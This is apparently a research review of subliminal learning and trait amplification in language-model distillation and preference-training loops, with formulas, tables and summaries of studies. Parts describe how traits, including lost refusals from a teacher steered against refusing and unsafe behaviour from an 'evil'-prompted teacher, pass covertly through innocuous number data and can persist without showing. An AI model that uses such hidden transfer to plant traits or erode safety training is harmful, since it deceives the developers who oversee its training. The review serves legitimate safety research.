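Each doubling of the number of generations multiplies the reading by 2^(−0.11), or about 0.93, a drop of about 7%. The reading therefore falls by the same percentage from generation one to two as from five to ten. When the researchers fitted the curve to the first seven generations, it predicted 0.589, 0.582 and 0.575 for the next three. The measured values were 0.587, 0.583 and 0.575.

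If the curve continued, the reading would be 0.51 at generation 30 and 0.45 at generation 100. A power law falls toward zero without reaching it, and this one would take about 545 generations to halve the first student's reading.

A good fit over ten generations can't rule out a floor, a level at which the trait stops fading. The next table compares the power law with an invented curve that falls toward a floor of 0.56, closing about 24% of the remaining distance each generation.

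| Generation | Power law | Curve with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

The curves never differ by more than about 0.01 during the first ten generations, so no one could tell them apart unless the reading kept falling well past generation ten.

The keyword rates are noisier and don't settle the question either. Vo and colleagues compared a curve that loses 9% of its value per generation with one that levels off at 23%. The curve with the floor fitted slightly better, even after a penalty for its extra parameter, but the pooled rate at generation ten was 21.1%, a little below that floor. By generation 30, the steady decline would bring the rate to about 3%, so a longer experiment could easily distinguish these two curves. A decline that keeps slowing would fall between them and be harder to identify.

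A steady decline also fits one of the three chains poorly. Starting from the first student's 58%, the decline fitted to all ten generations predicts a final rate of 30%, but the actual rate was 18%.

### A theorem about one small step

In their work on subliminal transfer (*Nature*, 2026), Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why a hidden trait survives at all. If a teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on any of the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, moves the student toward the teacher, or at least not away from it.

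A simplified version with squared error shows why. Let Δ be a small change in the weights that turned the shared starting model into the teacher, made by one step of gradient descent on the teacher's own training loss. For the owl teacher, that is its loss on owl text. On an input x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by approximately J(x)Δ, where J(x) describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. A student that takes a small step to reduce this difference changes its weights by

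δ = η Σ J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ,

where η is a small positive step size and the sum covers the training inputs. The overlap between the two changes is

Δ · δ = η Σ ‖J(x)Δ‖²,

which can't be negative, because it is a sum of squares. The teacher's change pointed downhill on its own loss, so to a first approximation the student's step can't go uphill on it. Nothing in the argument requires x to mention owls.

The theorem guarantees very little about how far the student moves. If the teacher's change barely affects the numbers, J(x)Δ is close to zero and the student hardly moves. The theorem also covers only a single small step, while the first student in each of the three chains took roughly 2,500 to 3,600 steps.

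Over many generations, the outcome depends on how much of the trait each student keeps. Let rₖ be the share of generation k's trait that generation k + 1 retains. After n rounds beyond the first student, the remaining share is

r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ.

The theorem suggests at most that these factors are not negative. If every factor is 0.9, the product shrinks toward zero. If the factors instead rise quickly toward 1, as with rₖ = 1 − 1/(k + 1)² (0.75, 0.89, 0.94, ...), the product never falls below one half, so the trait never fades completely.

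In Vo and colleagues' chains, average retention of the activation reading rose from 0.955 per round between generations one and five to 0.985 between generations five and ten. But rising retention doesn't prove that there is a floor. Under the power law, retention also approaches 1, yet round k still loses about 0.11/k of what remains. The sum of these fractional losses grows without limit, so the trait fades toward zero. A floor exists only if the losses shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite, and neither the theorem nor ten generations of data can show whether they do.

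The theorem may also explain less about language models than it seems to. It concerns plain gradient descent, but Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent did not pass on the trait in their language models, even when the student's final training loss was about as low as with Adam, the usual optimiser. Adam scales each weight's update separately. Without that scaling, a few weights with very large gradients outweighed the small, consistent signal of the trait. Other researchers reported success with plain gradient descent after tuning the settings, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

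### Students that stop mentioning owls

Every model in the three chains used the same system prompt, an instruction that precedes the user's message, in training and when writing its numbers. According to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us*, the default for this model family is "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." That prompt has nothing to do with owls, yet when Vo and colleagues removed it, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning them.

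| System prompt | Owl mentions at generation 10, in 180 answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 38 |
| None | 0 |
| "You are ChatGPT, a helpful assistant made by OpenAI." | 3 |

The activation reading, however, stayed positive on all 20 questions in every chain, though it was only about 30% of the same students' reading with the default prompt.

Without the default prompt, the first generation of students already mentioned owls in only two of 180 answers, compared with 100 of 180 with it. The original teachers still mentioned them in 75–87% of answers without the prompt. The preference the teachers learned from owl text depended much less on the default prompt than the one the students learned from numbers.

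The researchers attribute this to the students learning to show the preference only in their training context. They point to earlier experiments in which the trait still passed when the default prompt was absent from both training and testing, so transfer seems to depend on the two matching. *Inoculation Prompting* found a similar effect, but the cause is probably different, because only prompts that described the trait suppressed it, and neutral prompts did not work.

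To test whether the trait was still usable, the researchers measured how each tenth-generation student's activations differed from the base model's under the default prompt. They then scaled up this difference and added it to the base model's activations while it wrote its answers. With no system prompt, the base model mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers. The same procedure with differences from the two control chains produced no mentions of owls.

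The result shows that the students had acquired a change that can produce owl mentions even without the system prompt. It doesn't show that the whole change is active when the prompt is missing, because the researchers measured it with the prompt present. The push was also large, almost as long as the layer's usual activations. At half the strength, the rate of owl mentions without a system prompt was only 5–8%. The students may therefore fail to mention owls without the prompt because their shift is then too weak.

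The control chain with only 444 examples gives another reason not to trust a positive reading by itself. With the default prompt, its students had readings of about 25 to 31 in raw units, and the silent students of the main chains had about 26 to 31, yet only the silent students' direction could make the base model mention owls. The fairer comparison leaves out the system prompt for both, and the control chain's reading was then close to zero. The silent students seem to carry something specific to their own chains, but the size of the reading doesn't show how much of the preference they could still express.

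Vo and colleagues did not test whether removing the direction from a student stopped the owl mentions. Blank and colleagues ran this kind of test after one round of distillation. With a teacher fine-tuned to prefer cats, removing the direction from the student eliminated more than 80% of the preference, and adding it to the base model reproduced 58%. The direction therefore accounts for much of the trait in a first student, and it may well do so in a tenth.

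A trait score of zero may depend on the system prompt used in the test, which is a practical problem for developers. It is also unclear whether a student that never mentions owls under any prompt could pass the preference on. If it could, a chain might carry the trait without showing it. Vo and colleagues suggest testing this by continuing a chain after the keyword rate reaches zero, but they have not done so.

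### How far the result travels

The three chains were not a random sample, because the researchers picked two of the three starting teachers for how often their number outputs passed the filter. They had trained eight teachers that differed only in random seed, and all eight mentioned owls in every test answer. But the share of number outputs that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, possibly because some teachers kept writing about owls when asked for numbers. A randomly chosen teacher might leave its first student with too little data to learn the preference.

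The adapter also affected the results. When the researchers used larger adapters, the new teachers wrote about owls in 72–83% of their number outputs. The filter discarded most of these outputs, and the teachers' first students mentioned owls in fewer than 2% of answers. All these experiments trained adapters rather than the full set of weights. Blank and colleagues found no subliminal transfer of the preference with full fine-tuning in any of the three models they tested.

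The trait was a single, harmless and very strong preference in one model. A mild tendency toward flattery might fade faster, or might last longer if the base model already tends to flatter. Also, the first teacher learned its preference through fine-tuning. In Blank and colleagues' one-round experiments, students of a fine-tuned teacher picked up less of the preference than students of a prompted one, so a chain that starts with a prompted teacher could begin with a higher level of the trait.

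In a re-prompted loop, every teacher would also be prompted again to prefer owls before writing its numbers. The later rounds in Vo and colleagues' chains each lost only about 3% of the activation reading, so even a weak effect from the prompt might stop the decline. That depends on whether the prompt still changes the numbers once the model already prefers owls, which nobody appears to have tested over several generations.

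## How much of a prompted trait one round passes on

In a re-prompted loop with fresh starts, the share of the teacher's trait that each student keeps helps decide whether the trait ever rises above the first teacher's level. Let xₖ be generation k's distance above the base model in log-odds, measured without the prompt. As in the constant-odds model, suppose the prompt always adds the same amount d, but let each student keep only a share f of its teacher's distance from the base model. Then

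xₖ₊₁ = f (xₖ + d).

The first teacher is the base model with the prompt, so its distance is d. Over many rounds, the students' distance approaches fd / (1 − f), which exceeds d only if f is greater than one half. The table gives the students' distances without the prompt, as multiples of d.

| Share kept per round | First student | Fifth student | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
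| 50% | 0.50 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 2.29 | 3.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 3.69 | 9.00 |

If each round passes on a quarter of the trait, the trait barely grows after the second round, but if each round passes on 90%, it keeps growing for twenty rounds or more. This limit on growth does not apply when the weights carry over from one round to the next.

Almost all measurements of f come from single rounds. They involve different kinds of teachers, and many concern hidden traits, so they are only a rough guide to what a cheerful prompt would do.

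### Prompted, fine-tuned and steered teachers

Cloud and colleagues showed that both prompted and fine-tuned teachers can pass on a hidden trait, and later work has often used prompted teachers, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). Blank and colleagues tried to pass on a preference for cats in three ways: by prompting the teacher, by fine-tuning it, and by steering it while it wrote.

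The prompted teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, instructed to love cats, think about them all the time and let that love into every answer. After training on the teacher's number sequences, students named the cat as their favourite animal in 67.7% of answers, compared with 2.0% for the base model. The 95% confidence interval for the students' rate was wide, from 49% to 86% over six training runs. If the prompted teacher would have named cats nearly every time, the students kept about two thirds of the change.

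The fine-tuned teacher learned its preference from 400 questions and answers, such as a question about its favourite animal with the answer "Cats". Its students reached only 19.2%, even after nine passes over the data. The main experiments with prompted teachers used two passes, and the effect was less clear when the researchers extended the training to ten. The two percentages are therefore not strictly comparable.

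The gap may depend on how widely each teacher applies the trait. The prompt calls for love of cats in every answer, including answers made of numbers, while the 400 examples show the model what to say when someone asks about animals. This would fit Vo and colleagues' result. Their fine-tuned teachers brought up owls almost everywhere, and the first students of those teachers still mentioned owls in 56% of answers. Those students also trained on more sequences, which could explain some of the difference.

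Blank and colleagues made the steered teacher by removing the prompt and adding the average change it had caused in the activations. In tests with several adapter settings, students of this teacher named cats about twenty times as often as the base model did. When the researchers kept the prompt but removed the direction of that change from the teacher's activations, students picked up almost none of the preference. Most of what the prompt contributed to the numbers therefore seems to lie along one direction.

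A prompted trait may not pass on at all if no single direction captures the prompt's effect well. Steering could not make four of 16 animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) favourites, and students did not pick up those preferences either. Steering worked for peacocks, but the students needed ten passes over the data instead of two. Some broader personas did pass through numbers. When asked to describe itself in a few words, a student of a pirate teacher claimed to be the rum-swilling captain of the *Black Pearl*.

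A student's internal change can be much smaller than its teacher's. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), 30 students across six traits moved on average 26% as far as their teachers had along the direction produced by the teacher's prompt. The cosine between the two changes was 0.63, where 1 means the same direction. Dividing 0.26 by 0.63 suggests that a typical student's change was about 41% as long as its teacher's, and that a large part of it pointed in other directions. Even a quarter of the teacher's movement could produce most of the behaviour if the prompt pushes the teacher much further than the behaviour requires.

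### A transfer ratio for lost refusals

König and colleagues measured how the share passed to the student changes with the trait's strength in the teacher. The trait was willingness to answer harmful requests. They found the direction that distinguishes a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, then subtracted it at five strengths to weaken the model's tendency to refuse. The altered teacher answered 1,000 harmless prompts. A new copy of the original model trained on those answers, while a control student trained on an unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts. GPT-4.1 then judged how each model handled 100 harmful requests.

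Let T be the teacher's rate of unsafe answers and S the student's. The transfer ratio is

τ = (S_steered − S_control) / (T_steered − T_unsteered).

A value of 0 means nothing passed on, and 1 means the student's rate rose as much as the teacher's. The table leaves out the weakest steering, which barely changed the teachers. The last column gives the ratio in log-odds, a calculation König and colleagues did not do.

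| Model | Steering strength | Teacher unsafe | Student unsafe | τ | Ratio in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.10 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 | −0.25 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.10 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.15 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 | 0.47 |
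| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.25 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 | 0.56 |

The Llama students took on 25–32% of their teachers' loss of safety at the two strongest settings and stayed close to the control student's 2% at the weaker ones. The Qwen students took on more at every setting, up to 61%.

König and colleagues describe a sharp threshold in Llama and suggest that its safety training resists the signal until the teacher is badly compromised. The threshold looks less sharp in log-odds, but that depends on a rise from 2% to 5%, which is only three answers, and the negative values in the first row come from a single answer. The difference between the models is better supported. A Qwen teacher at 23% produced a student at 12%, while a Llama teacher at 45% produced one at only 5%.

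The experiment has no teacher steered in a random direction, so some of the students' unsafe answers might come from training on the output of any disturbed model rather than from the particular direction. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs on the harmful requests were degenerate.

König and colleagues ran one round and leave open whether the effect accumulates over several. Their Qwen results allow a rough guess for a seeded loop. The strongest teacher, at 92%, produced a student at 60%. A steered teacher at about 60% produced a student at 25%, and one at about 25% produced a student at 12%. If trained teachers passed on as much as steered teachers with the same score, the trait would fall from 92% to 60%, then 25%, then 12% over three rounds. This probably overstates the decline, since Vo and colleagues' chains lost far more in the first round than in any later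 one.

### New examples and repeated ones

The share also depends on how much the teacher writes. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, trained students on different numbers of sequences from prompted teachers. They also trained a matched control for each student on sequences from a teacher without the trait. They counted a preference as specific only if the intended animal or plant gained more than every alternative on a fixed list after they subtracted the control's scores.

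With 1,000 sequences, only 2 of 16 animal preferences passed this test, compared with 14 of 16 with 40,000. For plants, the count rose from 2 of 16 with 10,000 sequences to 11 of 16 with 100,000. Small data sets often passed on a similar preference instead. Students of a teacher that loved tigers might prefer lions, and several plant preferences became a preference for ferns or roses. A developer who scores only the intended trait would miss these substitutions.

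Dong and colleagues also gave a teacher an "evil" system prompt and had it write only numbers. They tested its students on 300 open questions. Three language models judged the answers, as did five people who did not know which model had written them.

| Training data | Unsafe, language-model judges | Unsafe, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 sequences | 10.7% | 11.7% |
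| 20,000 sequences | 23.0% | 25.3% |
| 40,000 sequences | 33.7% | 38.0% |

The rate was still rising at 40,000 sequences, although each additional sequence had less effect. A larger data set also means more training steps, so the researchers ran a separate test in which every student trained on 60,000 rows and only the number of distinct rows varied. Preferences came through more strongly as that number increased, but the effect eventually levelled off.

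When one prompt asked for both an animal and a plant preference, the preference mentioned first passed on more strongly. The second was weak in small and medium data sets and became clearer only in large ones. Mixing data from prompts in both orders made the two preferences more even in strength. In a prompt with a dozen statements about character, f may therefore differ from one statement to the next.

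Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why new samples are needed in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*. Their teacher was a model with a single known steering vector added, and their student could learn only a vector of the same kind, so they could compare the two vectors directly. A few hundred number sequences were enough to recover the vector almost exactly when the student trained on the teacher's full token probabilities, but tens of thousands were not enough when it trained on the sampled tokens.

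Their explanation divides the vector into directions. Some strongly affect which numbers the model writes, and others hardly affect them. Let λ measure this effect for one direction and δ be the teacher's component along it. With step size η, the student after k training steps has recovered

[1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ] δ,

plus an error from the random choice of tokens. If training continues long enough, the variance of that error approaches 1 / (Nλ), where N is the number of training tokens. Directions with a small λ are therefore both slow to learn and easily lost in noise. If λ is a hundred times smaller, the student needs a hundred times as many tokens to bring the error down to the same level.

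More passes over the same data increase k but leave N unchanged. The student recovers more of the weak directions, but it also fits more of the noise in that sample. With 500 sequences, the error was lowest after 100 steps and then rose, while with 8,000 it was lowest after 880 steps. New answers to the same 500 prompts helped as much as answers to new prompts, so the number of independent samples mattered more than the variety of prompts.

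The most useful prediction for a developer is that training the student to match the teacher's full probabilities would raise f for a hidden trait without more data. Chen and colleagues did not test system prompts or adapters, and they caution that these may cause larger and less regular changes than a single vector.

### When the prompt asks for another identity

A prompt may also conflict with something that every answer reveals about the teacher. In an experiment from August 2026, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 1,000 questions while imitating one another. Half the data sets used a prompt that named the model to imitate, and the other half used three anonymous examples of its answers. The researchers removed explicit references to identity, then fine-tuned three other models on the data sets, producing 36 students.

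The imitation mostly did not affect which model family the students said they belonged to. They claimed to belong to the writer's family 17.7 percentage points more often than students trained on human answers did. The rate at which they claimed to belong to the imitated family differed by only 0.3 points from that of students trained on the same writer's normal answers, and the confidence interval included zero. There were exceptions, especially when DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on Gemini's answers.

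The students' writing style gave the opposite result. Imitation moved the teachers' answers 13.7 points toward the imitated model, as measured by a classifier trained to tell the three writers apart. The students' answers to new questions moved 10.6 points the same way, about 78% as far, after only 16 training steps in a single pass over 1,000 answers.

The identity result does not carry over to traits in general. The imitation prompt told teachers not to mention the other model, and the researchers filtered out any remaining references, which left little direct evidence of the new identity. Cheerfulness is more like style than identity, because the prompt changes the answers and the student can copy the change.

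Under other conditions, even a prompted identity can pass to the student. Dong and colleagues gave a Qwen teacher one of five identities in a system prompt and trained Gemma students on its number sequences. The prompted identity ranked first among the candidates with 20,000 sequences for Qwen, 50,000 for Llama and Mistral, and 100,000 for Claude and GPT. These students had far more examples than those in the imitation experiment, and their teacher was told it was another model rather than told to write like one. Either difference might explain the conflicting results.

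The student can also pick up traits that the teacher shows without a prompt. In another experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, with no trait prompt, denied about 44% of documented facts on topics sensitive to the Chinese government. The researchers trained a small Llama model on its answers to about 20,000 ordinary questions, after removing the few on such topics. The student denied about 35% of the facts, compared with about 1% before training. In a loop where every model descends from the same base model, the teacher's answers would likewise carry the base model's habits along with the prompted trait.

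### A persona passed to a fresh model

Another experiment comes close to two rounds of a re-prompted loop. It used an "awakened" persona from Reddit that talks about recursion and becoming. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 224 conversations to make it receptive to the persona. They then gave this model the persona prompt, had it write its side of 50 new conversations, and fine-tuned an untouched copy of GPT-4o on those conversations.

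Each model then rated seven descriptions of its own identity from −2 to +2, without a system prompt. The score was the rating of the awakened description minus the average of the other six. It was −1.08 for the untouched model, +0.88 for the first trained model and +1.38 for the second. Without the prompt, the second model favoured the persona more than its teacher did, as the growth argument predicts.

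Each score comes from only four trials and rates a description rather than behaviour. The two rounds also used different kinds of conversations. Some in the first round came from another hidden prompt, and the persona helped choose the topics in the second, so better training material could have caused the rise.

A second test shows that the persona did not pass on completely, since the prompt still made a large difference after the persona had been trained in twice. The first trained model, with the persona prompt, had to pick its own answer from pairs. It was right in 49 of 50 cases when the other answer came from the second model without the prompt, but in only 29 of 50, close to chance, when the second model had the prompt too.

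### A range for each kind of trait

For a visible trait, a student with plenty of data will probably keep at least three quarters of what the prompt adds. The 78% for writing style came from very little training, and Bhargava and colleagues' baked models came within 8% of the prompted model on instruction following. Neither result covers gloom or flattery, and a subtle trait that appears in few answers could transfer less well. But if f stays near that level and the prompt keeps its effect, repeated distillation can make the trait much stronger than it was in the first teacher.

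One round might pass on anywhere from none to about two thirds of a hidden trait. That range includes the one-half threshold, and identical training runs on the same preference can fall on either side of it. Most of these figures are percentages, but the threshold applies to log-odds, so a result such as Qwen's 61% is too close to one half to show which side of the threshold it falls on.

A developer can estimate f after one round from the rates at which the base model, the prompted teacher and the unprompted student show the trait. If those rates are 10%, 60% and 45%, the student has kept about 77% of the log-odds distance between the base model and the teacher, so f is about 0.77. The second round needs its own measurement because its teacher gets the trait partly from its weights and partly from its prompt, and the student may not pick up both parts equally well.

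## Whether growth needs preference training and carried-over weights

Under imitation, a student that copies its teacher exactly ends up with the same behaviour whatever weights it started from. Carrying weights over from one generation to the next can therefore affect a trait's growth only when copying is incomplete.

As before, x is a model's distance above the base model in log-odds, and d is the effect of the prompt. In one round, a student covers a fraction f of the gap between its starting point and its teacher. The table gives the next student's distance above the base model.

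| Loop | Fresh start | Carried-over weights |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded | f x | x |
| Re-prompted | f (x + d) | x + f d |

In a seeded loop, carried-over weights stop the trait from fading but don't strengthen it. In a re-prompted loop with carried-over weights, the trait grows by fd each round as long as the prompt keeps its effect. If f is 25%, the fifth student reaches 1.25d, compared with 0.33d under fresh starts. Carried-over weights therefore preserve earlier gains, but each new gain has to come from something else, which could be the returning prompt or preference training.

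### How DPO pushes a model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model π should earn a high reward r for its answers without moving too far from a frozen reference model π_ref. It maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β D(π ‖ π_ref),

and the best solution is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

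The parameter β controls how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference model. If one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, a β of 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the first by about 2.7, while a β of 0.1 multiplies them by about 22,000.

Older methods first train a separate model to predict the reward. DPO skips that step by assuming that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), a rule known as the Bradley–Terry model. The DPO loss then treats βg as the reward, where g is again the change in an answer's log-probability relative to the reference. Each training step pushes the two answers of a pair apart with a weight of

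σ( β [g(rejected) − g(chosen)] ).

When a round starts, the model and the reference are identical, so both values of g are zero and the weight is one half. With β at 0.1, the weight falls to about 0.12 when the gap between the two values reaches 20, so the push weakens during a round. If the developer makes the trained model the reference for the next round, both values of g return to zero and the weight returns to one half.

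*TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes a related danger when preference labels contain errors. A model distorted by those errors becomes the next reference model, so the distortion enters the next objective and can grow.

### A chain that prefers its own latest answers

Roe and colleagues always chose the latest model's answers over the initial model's, without anyone rating the answers for the trait. They did this to imitate users who prefer whatever is newest.

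A short calculation shows what these pairs reward. Let P₀ be the initial model and Pⱼ₋₁ the latest one. The Bradley–Terry reward that best explains the choices is

r(y) = log [Pⱼ₋₁(y) / P₀(y)],

so an answer scores well simply because the latest model gives it more often than the initial model did. Putting this reward into the solution above, with the latest model as the reference, gives

Pⱼ(y) ∝ Pⱼ₋₁(y) · [Pⱼ₋₁(y) / P₀(y)]^(1/β).

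If training reached this optimum, each cycle with carried-over weights would multiply the trait's distance from the initial model by 1 + 1/β. If each cycle instead started from the initial model, that model would also be the reference, and the factor would be 1/β. For a β of 0.1, the factors are 11 and 10, so the trait should grow very quickly either way.

Real training stops far short of that. In these experiments, a cycle was one pass over a small set of pairs, with a weight update after every two pairs. The next table assumes that β is 0.1 and that each student covers only 5% of the distance from its starting point to the optimum. The initial model is cheerful in 10% of its answers and the seed model in 15%.

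| Cycle | Carried-over weights | Fresh start |
|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 15% | 15% |
| 1 | 18% | 12% |
| 2 | 24% | 11% |
| 3 | 35% | 11% |
| 4 | 54% | 10% |
| 5 | 79% | 10% |
| 6 | 96% | 10% |

With carried-over weights, even a small step adds to the earlier ones, and each step is larger than the last because the contrast with the initial model has grown. A fresh student's training target is ten times as far from the initial model as its teacher is, but training covers only 5% of that distance, so the student ends up half as far out as its teacher. In this simple model, as under imitation, the starting weights matter because training is incomplete.

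### What happened in Qwen3-4B

Roe and colleagues seeded Qwen3-4B-Instruct with 100 preference pairs for each of four traits, then used 40 to 160 pairs in each later cycle and values of β from 0.025 to 0.4. For superstitious optimism ("lucky") and mystical bliss, the score after seeding was close to the initial model's. In later cycles, "lucky" grew in every run with 80 or more pairs per cycle, and some runs ended at an extreme. Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment hardly at all. The growth persisted across a range of batch sizes and learning rates, so it was much less fragile than the few rises under SFT.

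A difference too small for the judge to detect was apparently enough to start the growth. This would fit the simple model, in which the first cycles add only a few points.

Most "lucky" runs stayed fairly coherent, though sentences shortened in some amplified runs. The models did not settle on one stock answer, and the estimated number of plausible next tokens at each point in an answer rose along with the trait. In the three runs that lost coherence badly, this number fell sharply after the second or third cycle. All three combined a low β with 120 or 160 pairs per cycle.

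The pairs reward every difference between the latest and the initial model, whether or not it belongs to the trait. "Lucky" and bliss, which grew most, both involve effusive language, so a general drift toward effusiveness might explain part of their growth. A control chain seeded with neutral answers would help measure that drift. The assumption that users keep preferring the newest answers is also extreme, because real users might stop once the trait became tiresome.

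In another version, the rejected answers came from the checkpoint before the latest one, not from the initial model. The "lucky" trait again grew reliably. The researchers expect growth whenever the latest model shows more of the trait than the previous one, even if the judge cannot detect the difference.

The simple model fits this result less well. Because the pairs now reward only the most recent change, the model predicts that each step would be half as large as the one before and that cheerfulness would level off near 22%. The Adam optimiser may explain the discrepancy, since it rescales updates so that a weak but consistent signal can move the weights almost as far as a strong one.

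### Fresh starts under DPO

When every student restarted from the initial model, "lucky" and misanthropy scores stayed close to that model's level. Roe and colleagues then tried to make "lucky" grow by keeping the learning rate constant instead of letting it decline, raising the number of pairs per cycle to 600, and testing learning rates up to 30 times higher. The trait grew only with both a constant learning rate and a large set of pairs, and its score stopped rising after the second cycle. High learning rates mostly produced incoherent models.

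Too little training can't be the whole explanation, because a fresh student with 600 pairs makes 300 updates, as many as a model with carried-over weights makes in five cycles of 120 pairs. The data might explain the difference. With carried-over weights, the chosen answers come from the model that is about to train on them, and they become more extreme as the model does. A fresh student gets a single set of answers from a teacher that may barely show the trait, and more training on the same weak contrast may not help much.

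The experiment also reset the weights and the reference together, because the reference was always the model that the student started from. Under DPO, the reference determines where training would eventually end, and the starting weights affect how far the student gets. A chain that carried over its weights but kept the initial model as its reference would show which matters more. In such a chain, the push would weaken over the cycles because g would never return to zero.

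### Carried-over weights without preferences

To test whether continuous training was enough by itself, Roe and colleagues repeated the main DPO experiment with imitation instead of DPO. They trained one Qwen3-4B model repeatedly on documents it had written, without going back to the initial model. The trait did not grow significantly in any of these runs.

Some reruns of the hopelessness chat chains used carried-over weights. With the original seed models, hopelessness grew in 16 of 30 of these reruns, compared with 20 of 30 with fresh starts. With retrained seed models, it grew in none of the 30, the same as with fresh starts. Carrying the weights over therefore did not make growth more frequent in these reruns. The rates are weak evidence of how common growth is, because these settings had produced growth before.

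| Training | Fresh start | Carried-over weights |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Mostly level or fading, with exceptions such as hopelessness | No growth with documents; hopelessness grew about as often as with fresh starts |
| Preference pairs | Almost no growth | Reliable growth for "lucky" and bliss |

In these experiments, growth was reliable only with both preference training and carried-over weights. However, all of the loops were seeded, so nothing in the imitation runs added new pressure toward the trait. The table therefore can't show whether preference pairs are necessary when something else, such as a prompt reapplied in later generations, provides that pressure.

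### Selection combined with imitation

A developer can also change the data instead of the loss, by training on only some of the model's answers. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when people choose which answers to keep. In their example, an image generator offers four pictures and the user keeps one. The next model trains by imitation on only the pictures that users kept.

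In the mathematical version, each user sees K samples and picks sample x with a probability proportional to exp(r(x)), where r measures how much people like it. When K is very large, the next model's distribution is

pₜ₊₁(x) ∝ pₜ(x) · exp(r(x)),

and after t rounds it is

pₜ(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(t r(x)).

This is the RLHF solution with β equal to 1/t. Repeated selection therefore has the same effect as training directly for the reward with an ever smaller penalty for leaving the original model. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that, for any K of at least 2,

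Eₜ₊₁[eʳ] ≥ Eₜ[eʳ] + ((K − 1) / K) · Varₜ[eʳ] / e^(r*),

where r* is the highest reward the original model can reach. The gain depends on the variance because users can only choose between answers that differ. In the long run the model produces only samples with the highest reward, in the same relative proportions as the original model did.

Suppose users choose between two answers and, when only one is cheerful, pick it 73% of the time. If the first model is cheerful in 10% of its answers, this mild preference raises the share to 47% after five rounds and 92% after ten, because it applies in every round.

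This growth needs neither DPO nor carried-over weights. The theory assumes that each new model matches the selected data exactly, so a student that doesn't inherit weights would learn the same distribution as one that does. It also assumes that a model can represent any distribution and that people's tastes stay fixed. Real students learn from limited samples, so they could lose some of the gain in copying, or all of it if selection is weak.

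The paper's experiments used small artificial data sets and images. In one, a model trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures in ten classes, generated 50,000 images per round, and selection kept 2,500 of them. When selection favoured images that a classifier recognised as airplanes, airplanes came to dominate the output within ten rounds. When it favoured images the classifier was confident about, whatever their class, the numbers of images per class still became increasingly uneven. Selecting for one quality can therefore strengthen another that is correlated with it.

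Mixing in original data limits the change. If one sixth of the training data comes from selection and the rest from a source that is cheerful 10% of the time, at most 25% of the data can be cheerful, however strongly users select for it. Ferbach and colleagues prove a general limit on how far the model can move if selected samples make up less than 1/K of the data. In their image experiment, training on one third selected data kept the classes roughly balanced, while the reward rose and then levelled off. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data was not enough when attackers manipulated the selection.

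### When developers and users both select

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Game*, extend this theory to two groups. The model's owner first selects which outputs the model learns from. The public then selects which of the new model's outputs survive online and become part of later training data. Both select by the Bradley–Terry rule, and their preferences never change.

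If the two groups' favourite answers overlap fully or partly, the chain converges on the answers that both like best. Suppose the developer likes accurate answers best and users like flattering ones best. Over many rounds, only answers that are both accurate and flattering would remain. So a trait can spread even if the developer never selects for it, as long as it is compatible with what the developer wants.

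Falahati and colleagues conclude that if the owner's and the public's favourite answers do not overlap, the owner's favourites win and the public only chooses among them. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the update rule. If the pools are large and both selections feed into the next model, each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r_owner) and exp(r_public). The order of the selections makes no difference, so the chain should settle on the answers with the highest total reward, which might be a compromise.

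The paper also proves that when the groups disagree, repeated selection of this kind cannot have three properties at once: keeping both groups' distinctive favourites, giving the groups equal influence, and reaching a result that doesn't depend on the first model. The proof assumes that students match their data perfectly.

Their language experiment used GPT-2 and a simple trait, the number of words in a response. In each round, the owner selected 1,000 sentences, the model trained on them and wrote 2,000 responses, and the public selected 1,000 of those. When the owner and the public both preferred a length of four words, the average reached four within ten rounds. Imitation with selection can therefore change a measurable property of text, at least in a small model.

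The results for conflicting preferences are less clear. The average settled at around four words, but the paper gives the owner's preferred range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another. Four words would be a compromise if the first range is correct, but would fall within the owner's preference if the second is.

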